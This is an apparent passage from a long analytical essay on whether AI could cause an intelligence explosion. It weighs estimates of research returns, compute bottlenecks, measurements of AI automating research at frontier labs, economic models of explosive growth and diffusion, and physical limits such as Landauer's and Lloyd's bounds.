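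The best reply is that the research loop doesn't depend on intelligence growing in proportion to computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. And if each doubling of efficiency raises performance by one step, the steps speed up when the doublings do. But this would be an explosion in the amount of research, and Ord points out that this falls short of the intelligence explosion Good described.

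Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's argument for the Singularity. Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, so a growing effort should do much better. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort was growing all along, so Bostrom's argument fails as stated. But chip research had an r of about 5, so it would have passed the test even with the mistake corrected.

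One reader of Harris's summary objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can replace human workers and an economy can keep adding more AI. Another reader answered that Thorstad doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive. He lists them among five reasons for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. In a separate objection, a third reader argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves, because human science is a by-product of abilities like tool use. If so, intelligence far above the human level is possible, but we can infer little from this about how quickly anyone could reach it.

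Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, and estimates of r are the most direct way to meet it.

### What the estimates of r say

To estimate r for AI software, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the workforce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines several data sets and finds that each year AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies becomes about 2.4 times as large. The logarithms of these multiples give growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and therefore an r of 1.07. The table compares this estimate with earlier ones that he collected.

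| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below it. The growth of efficiency is the most important input and also the least certain. One study inferred from the falling price of a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science that efficiency more than triples each year. Another retrained older systems with and without particular innovations and accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of model size. The rest came from changes that help more as models get bigger, and such gains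 might be much harder to find if companies had to stop adding computers.

All these estimates also credit researchers with progress that may be due to greater computing power. AI companies hired more people, but they also bought far more computing power for experiments. If those experiments drove much of the progress, r for researchers alone is lower than the values in the table.

### Computing power for experiments

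An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better training method works. A million AI researchers with very few computers for experiments might therefore achieve little more than a thousand could. This shortage matters less if computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, companies raise the ratio of computing power to researchers by about 2 percent when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is close to zero, they hardly change the ratio, because each researcher needs a roughly fixed amount of computing power.

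The table shows how much research effort grows in a standard economic formula when the number of researchers rises but the computing power for experiments stays the same. The formula gives researchers and computing power equal weight.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whenever σ is below 1, a software explosion is possible only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed staff of humans could then produce an explosion without help from AI. When σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before.

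To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on wages, computing prices, staff and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model of these choices gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

But to find out whether an idea works on the best models, a company may have to test it on a model nearly that large. The best models grew so fast that such tests became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, rather than the number of calculations, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers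 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates give opposite answers, and each has a serious weakness. If the simple model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed enormously. The model based on experiments relies on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the share of computing power that goes to research, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. They had 27 observations, one for each company and year.

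The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth the size always predicts what will happen on the largest one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but that gain happens only once and the bottleneck remains. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests how large models will perform. More efficient software wouldn't be enough, because it makes the experiments and the frontier models more powerful in the same proportion.

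### Many weak researchers and a few strong ones

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his example, it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI work each computer can do on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for substitution between tasks. At that value, a company that had automated half of its research tasks could work at most about six times as fast, even with unlimited computing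 power. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers must cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

The r of 1.07 measures efficiency. Tadepalli calculated a matching figure for capability using METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. He combined them with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests and estimated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After removing the progress that came from larger training runs, he found returns of 3.45. AI seems to be learning new research tasks more than fast enough for an explosion, so the uncertain part is whether it is becoming cheap enough to run.

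Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

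His model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments use, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also treats AI systems that choose research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency. This may make an explosion look harder, and nobody knows which simplification matters more.

### How much research AI does now

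In September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic published *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, which estimates how much of the company's work on its models is automated. They sorted this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had Anthropic's own models rate how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1 percent in February. The company published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each.

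*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tracked how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for long periods without help. In October the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

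Both measurements suggest that capability is rising very quickly, but they don't give a value for r because they don't measure how much better the software became as a result. The uneven results at OpenAI also make Tadepalli's figure for capability less reliable. He assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but success evidently also depends on the kind of task. If a few kinds stay difficult, they could delay research for much longer than the average suggests.

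### How much faster research has become

The most thorough attempt to measure the overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal test results, computing budgets and staff numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

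METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this a very uncertain judgement. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change.

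An acceleration of this size doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when AI did very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's starting period begins at about the same time, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration.

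The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes more cautiously that METR saw no *obvious* bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

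The absence of bottlenecks slightly supports the forecast of an explosion, but a doubling in speed is compatible with any value of r. While AI is taking over research work, the research workforce grows rapidly, so progress speeds up even if r is well below 1. The value of r determines what happens once little is left to automate. In Tadepalli's model, a company that had completely automated 26 percent of its research could work at most about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic's 26 percent isn't complete automation, but the comparison shows that partial automation alone can account for a speed-up about as large as the one METR found. A shortage of computing power for experiments might also appear only once there are many more AI researchers.

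Simpler statistics are even harder to interpret. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR used this to estimate how much faster the company's research had become. Suppose researchers once spent half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made the coding instant, they could spend only twice as much time on the other work, so they would produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the new code isn't very useful. Kwa says his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

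Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't a reliable alternative. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because few people took part and previous research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that a system able to design its own successor without people does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

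### Slowing an explosion, and noticing one

If r is above 1, a company could still prevent an explosion by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how many it would have to move. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, which makes r about 1.39. (A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, but the explosion depends only on the ratio.)

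Moving a constant share of the workforce to other work delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. With these values, moving half of the AI researchers makes the explosion take about 2.6 times as long. To prevent it, the company has to move a growing share as the software improves. Suppose the fraction still working on better AI falls as A^(−γ), with A starting at 1. The exponent λ in the growth equation then becomes λ(1 − γ). Growth is exactly exponential when this equals β, which happens at γ = 1 − 1/r. For an r of 1.39, γ is 0.28. By the time the software is ten times as good, 47 percent of the workforce has to be doing other work, and by the time it is a thousand times as good, 85 percent does.

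The share of the workforce that the company would have to move depends heavily on r. With Tadepalli's value of 1.07, it would be only 14 percent at ten times the starting level and 36 percent at a thousand times. Li and colleagues also show that preventing an explosion doesn't guarantee safety. In one of their examples, growth is only exponential and nearly all the AI researchers work on overseeing AI, but their oversight methods keep falling further behind.

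A company that wanted to respond this way would first have to notice that growth was accelerating. Li and colleagues model improvements as separate, random events that become more frequent as the software gets better. They assume that software efficiency initially doubles about every four and a half months, and ask how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth with a 5 percent chance of error. If each improvement makes the software 1 percent better, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about six and a half months and leaves about ten months before the model's growth becomes infinite. If each improvement doubles the software's efficiency, the observer needs to see only nine, but this takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months.

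These figures are illustrations, and they make an explosion look easier to detect than it would be, because they assume an observer who knows the normal rate of progress in advance and sees every improvement as it happens. Outsiders see mostly papers and new models, often months after the work that led to them. If progress comes in a few large steps, outsiders might not be able to tell that r was above 1 until the explosion was nearly over.

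## From faster AI research to faster technology, and the physical limits

A company that doubles the pace of AI research gets better AI systems sooner. A Singularity in technology also requires people or machines to use those systems to produce new medicines, power stations and materials, and much of that work happens outside a computer. Suppose a new battery takes ten months to develop, nine for design and calculation and one for testing. If AI makes the design and calculation instantaneous, the battery still takes a month, so development is only ten times faster. A more capable AI system can't improve on that unless it also shortens the test.

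Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The law assumes that the steps stay the same. But the battery's designers might use their unlimited calculating power to pick better candidates and test fewer of them, or they might build more test rigs. Economists measure how far such substitution can go with an elasticity, σ, which they also use to measure whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Much of the disagreement about AI and technology comes from different estimates of σ.

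### Tasks that stay slow

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They treat production as many tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and assume that σ is below 1, so plenty of output from one task can't fully make up for a lack of output from another. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The tasks that are still slow then make up a growing share of the economy. This is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. For example, machines made American farms much more productive, and farming shrank to less than 1 percent of the economy.

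Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made only modest gains, partly because a law of physics, Carnot's theorem, limits how much heat an engine can turn into useful work. A station that uses steam at 600°C and releases its waste heat at 25°C can convert at most 66 percent, and the best coal-fired stations already convert over 40 percent. Even a superintelligent engineer couldn't double their efficiency, but could build solar panels instead. A law that limits one process therefore doesn't necessarily limit what people want from it.

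Aghion and his co-authors also ask when automation would make growth explode. If machines do all the production and technology improves steadily, growth keeps speeding up but output stays finite. If machines also do all the research, the equations have a finite-time singularity, unless new ideas get harder to find too quickly. A singularity can occur while people still do some of the tasks if σ is exactly 1, but if σ is below 1, machines have to take over every task.

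In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much the remaining tasks matter. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by a little under 20 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75.

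These gains are surprisingly small, but they assume that nothing else changes. Unlimited cognitive work would also go into research on the other two thirds of the economy. Still, history supports a σ below 1. Charles Jones, a co-author of both studies, notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found in historical US data that uneven innovation across industries has slowed productivity growth.

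### Six signs of an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), worked out what statistics would look like if such an explosion were coming. He counted growth of more than 20 percent a year as a singularity. The final version of the study appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

In his model, growth explodes if companies can easily substitute computers and software for labour and everything else they use. He ran a simulation with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, but growth rises sharply after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 percent a year, even though workers receive a vanishing share of total income.

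The table lists his six signs and his results from data up to about 2015. The last column comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updated the exercise in July 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | unclear, σ close to 1 | dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | no break from recent levels |
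| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but about 100 years away | strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | no | dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | yes, but over 100 years away | mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | no | dropped for lack of regular data |

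Nordhaus got his dates by extending trends in a straight line. If capital's share of income kept rising at the recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100. In his simulation, growth is already explosive when the share is that high. But the simulated share also rises faster as growth speeds up, so a straight line could give a date that is decades too late.

The Stanford researchers added several signs, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. They rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation". Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because the researchers compare each series with a trend that they hold flat from 2010. A series that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can therefore end up in the strong category, which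 is what happened with capital's share of income.

One of their additions is a good test of whether machines are starting to build machines. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves without people, the owners of capital would get the whole dollar. Their share is flat or falling slightly.

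Economists disagree about how fast productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew 2.7 percent, nearly double the recent average (Fortune, 2026). The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent figures with those of 2009, when productivity rose because companies cut working hours faster than output fell. Both estimates for 2025 are far below 20 percent.

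All these signs are slow to appear. In Nordhaus's simulation, an economist who looked only at growth rates would have had no cause for alarm for decades. So his tests are good evidence that an explosion had not begun by 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether one will have begun by 2040.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human scientists, the following ten years will probably bring at least a century's worth of technological progress.

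MacAskill and Moorhouse use the standard research equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the values that Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the whole US economy. The returns to research, r, are then about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1, so technology in general can't accelerate by itself in their model. They assume that AI provides a huge and growing supply of researchers, enough to overcome the steeply diminishing returns.

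With these values, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year improves technology by 1.25 percent a year. Improving technology ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year to keep up that pace, because each advance makes the next one harder. Over ten years, this growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

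MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would easily supply this. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Each year, the computing power for running AI systems still doubles, and their software becomes 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these multiply research effort by about ten million in a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress. (They later put the conservative increase at ten billion, which doesn't match the scenario's growth rates.) The scenario is conservative only by comparison with recent trends, since it assumes ten more years of very fast software improvement.

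The model so far includes only thinking as an input to research. To account for laboratories and experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical inputs 30 percent. If physical inputs don't grow, the required increase in thinking rises from about 620-fold to roughly 7,400-fold, still far less than ten-million-fold.

But this version assumes that σ is 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold, and technology advances only 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would then need at least 6.5 times as many laboratories, instruments and technicians immediately, and more every year after that. The estimate of a century of progress in a decade depends far more on σ than on whether AI effort grows a millionfold or a billionfold.

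MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies. Progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset slow drug trials. AI scientists could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing its results, reuse old data, and replace many experiments with simulations. High returns would also attract investment in laboratories and robots.

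The point about averages is weaker than it looks if σ is below 1, because a century of progress in mathematics would then do little for an economy short of medicines and energy. The point about planning is stronger, since scientists often run badly designed experiments, but even a perfectly planned experiment can't yield more information than the instruments record. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear if further research depends more and more on steps that must happen one after another.

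They also consider how a tenfold speed-up would affect politics. If history since 1925 had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Because people wouldn't think any faster, it would feel as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even a tenfold speed-up, which is modest by the standards of the explosive reading, could put events beyond anyone's control.

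### Robots that pay for more robots

If laboratories and factories are the bottleneck, an explosion requires machines that build more of them. Without molecular assemblers, those machines are ordinary robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast these robots could multiply. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of all factories work on copies, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

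Robots might pay for themselves even faster. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and can work about five times as many hours a week as an employee. If the employee costs $50,000 a year, the robot does $250,000 worth of work a year. After perhaps $25,000 a year for power and maintenance, it covers its price in under six months. This holds only for the first robots, because wages and prices in those jobs would fall as robots filled them. It also assumes a robot can do the job, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

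Raw materials would slow this growth before energy did. People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that covering 2 percent of the oceans with solar panels could increase the energy supply about a hundredfold, but would take 20 billion tons of copper. That is about three times as much as all known and estimated deposits contain. They suggest that miners could extract copper from poorer rock, or engineers could use other metals. Both are plausible, though each would need an industry that doesn't exist yet. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, it would outgrow a hundredfold increase in supply in about 17 years.

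### Automation that trains its own successors

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) challenges the idea that slow tasks must hold everything back. In the paper's model, doing a task produces data about it, such as recordings of customer calls or a law firm's case files. Companies use this data, including data from human workers, to train AI systems, which take over the task once they can do it more cheaply than people.

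Slow tasks now have the opposite effect from the one they had in Aghion and his co-authors' model. When tasks can't replace one another, the economy has to keep doing the scarce ones, which generates data that eventually lets machines learn to do them too. If tasks can easily replace one another, the economy may concentrate on the ones machines already do well, and the rest may never generate enough data to be automated.

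How fast machines take over people's tasks depends on investment. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls slowly, as a power of time. For example, a share that fell in proportion to 1/t would be 10 percent after 10 years, 1 percent after 100 years and 0.1 percent after 1,000 years. But if companies reinvest their output in more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date, while wages eventually stagnate.

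This infinity can't happen, since the equations leave out building times and natural resources. The model is still useful because it shows how growth could keep accelerating even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and machines wear out quickly. Labour and capital don't have to be good substitutes today, so growth could accelerate without passing Nordhaus's first test beforehand. However, the model gives no date, and it assumes that every task leaves data a machine can learn from. That assumption would fail if parents insisted on a human kindergarten teacher or a law required a human judge.

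Jones and Tonetti put dates on a similar process, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across US business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. For the next 75 years, it hardly matters whether the last 3 percent of tasks are ever automated. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and every task is eventually automated, incomes become infinite around 2060.

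Their historical estimates are shaky. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but halving the tool's answers lowers that figure to at least 0.1.

People who expect faster growth object mainly that these forecasts start from the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that the fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger forecasts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That forecast may be wrong, but the historical record can't refute it, because machines have never been able to do most cognitive work.

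### The case for slow spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organizations change. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the invention of methods.

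Electric power was available for almost forty years before it did much for productivity. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and new skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a system that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones that doctors had already noticed. They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024,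 about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Jones gives another example in slides for a February 2026 talk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

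History is a good guide to how quickly a technology spreads as long as people do the adopting. An AI system that could redesign a company's procedures and train its staff would shorten the kind of delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors, and new companies could organize themselves around AI from the start. But customers, regulators and courts would still need time to decide whether to trust these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for medicine and transport but weaker for software, where a company can try a new tool in an afternoon.

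### What the first measurements show

Slow steps matter even in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but increased software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. As a rough interpretation using Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30 percent increase in releases would mean that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. Testing, deciding what to build and fitting the parts together could easily make up the rest. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing.

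The delay is longer in drug development. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to wait to see whether the patients' lungs deteriorate more slowly, and faster computers don't shorten that wait.

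A fixed delay is less of an obstacle than a fixed capacity, though. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, people would wait just as long for the first new drug but then get ten times as many every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about technology in general. But those trials would need ten times as many patients and doctors, and a delay would still limit how fast a technology can improve when each generation helps to build the next.

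The speed of construction limits AI itself. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected in its *World Energy Outlook* that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. It named delays in connecting to the grid as a constraint, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips into a working unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects companies won't build all of them.

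Doubling in five years means growth of about 15 percent a year. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario needs the computing power for running AI to double every year, so most of the growth in computing power would have to come from more efficient chips or from electricity that other computing uses now. The agency's projection covers policies that governments have already announced. A government that considered AI decisive for its economy or army could build faster, but new power lines and chip factories would still take time.

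### Heat, mass and the atoms in the galaxy

Nordhaus thought that efficiency could keep resources from holding back growth, citing computers as an example. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, needed about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a desktop computer in 2017. Jafari and colleagues are more cautious, and want anyone who claims that growth will run away to show that memory, data transfer, power and heat won't stop it first. Engineers can raise those limits with better designs, but some other limits follow from the laws of physics.

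The physicist Rolf Landauer found one of these in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the memory no longer holds any trace of which it was. The laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to make up for this lost possibility by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

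1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

AI chips of the mid-2020s use roughly 5 × 10^-13 joules for one simple operation. If each operation has to erase 100 bits, the physical limit is 2.9 × 10^-19 joules, so chips could become nearly two million times as efficient, or about 21 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip makers would reach the limit in about four decades.

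Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer can avoid most erasure by running steps that it could also reverse. Nobody has built a practical computer of this kind. Cooling the chips lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chips save.

Even without such tricks, the physical limits leave a great deal of room for more computing. The 1,000 terawatt-hours a year projected for data centres in 2030 is an average of 114 billion watts. At Landauer's limit, with 100 erased bits per operation, this would power about 4 × 10^29 operations per second. Nordhaus puts the capacity of a human brain at about 10^18 operations per second, so the same electricity could run the equivalent of 400 billion brains. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but even if this one is a thousand times too low, the electricity could still run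 the equivalent of 400 million.

Energy also limits a computer's speed. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated this limit from a theorem of quantum mechanics. Under the theorem, a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules (from E = mc²), so it can perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Reaching that limit would require turning the computer's entire mass into energy for computing. Lloyd compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion, so such a machine would be impractical.

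A graphics card weighs about a kilogram and performs around 10^15 simple operations per second, so Lloyd's bound is more than 10^35 times higher. Steady exponential growth at one doubling every two years would still close that gap, which is 119 doublings, in only about 240 years.

Ordinary economic growth can't continue forever either. The writer Holden Karnofsky popularized a calculation in 2021 that shows why. At 2 percent growth a year, the world economy would be about 6 × 10^68 times its present size after 8,000 years. The stars and gas of the Milky Way contain roughly 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Most of those atoms would also still be out of reach, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

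Growth measures value, and a better song or medicine doesn't need more atoms than a worse one, so the economy can grow for a while without using more material. Rich countries already get more value from each ton of material than they once did. But it's hard to imagine what people could do with a single atom that they would value more than everything the world now produces. Eight thousand years is less time than people have been farming, so even the growth that seems normal today must be a brief phase of history.

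These limits rule out the literal reading for any technology that uses matter and energy, but they constrain the explosive reading much less. An economy a thousand times as large as today's is only ten doublings away, which would take about 350 years at 2 percent growth and 25 years if automated factories doubled every two and a half years. Landauer's limit, Lloyd's limit and the number of atoms in the galaxy would not prevent growth on that scale.

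## Whether mathematics has an endpoint, and what AI has done to it

A theorem needs only an idea and a way to check it, while a new drug must be tested on patients and a new power station must be built. If AI can bring any field to an end, mathematics is therefore the obvious candidate, and in 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of its open problems, including some of the most famous. An endpoint could mean that people and machines have settled every mathematical truth, which logicians showed in the 1930s to be impossible. It could also mean that they have settled every question people now care about, or that machines make progress too fast for people to follow.

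### A problem that no method can solve

In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the British mathematician Alan Turing independently proved that no general method can settle every mathematical question. The standard example, which goes back to Turing, is the halting problem, the task of determining from a computer program's code whether it will ever stop.

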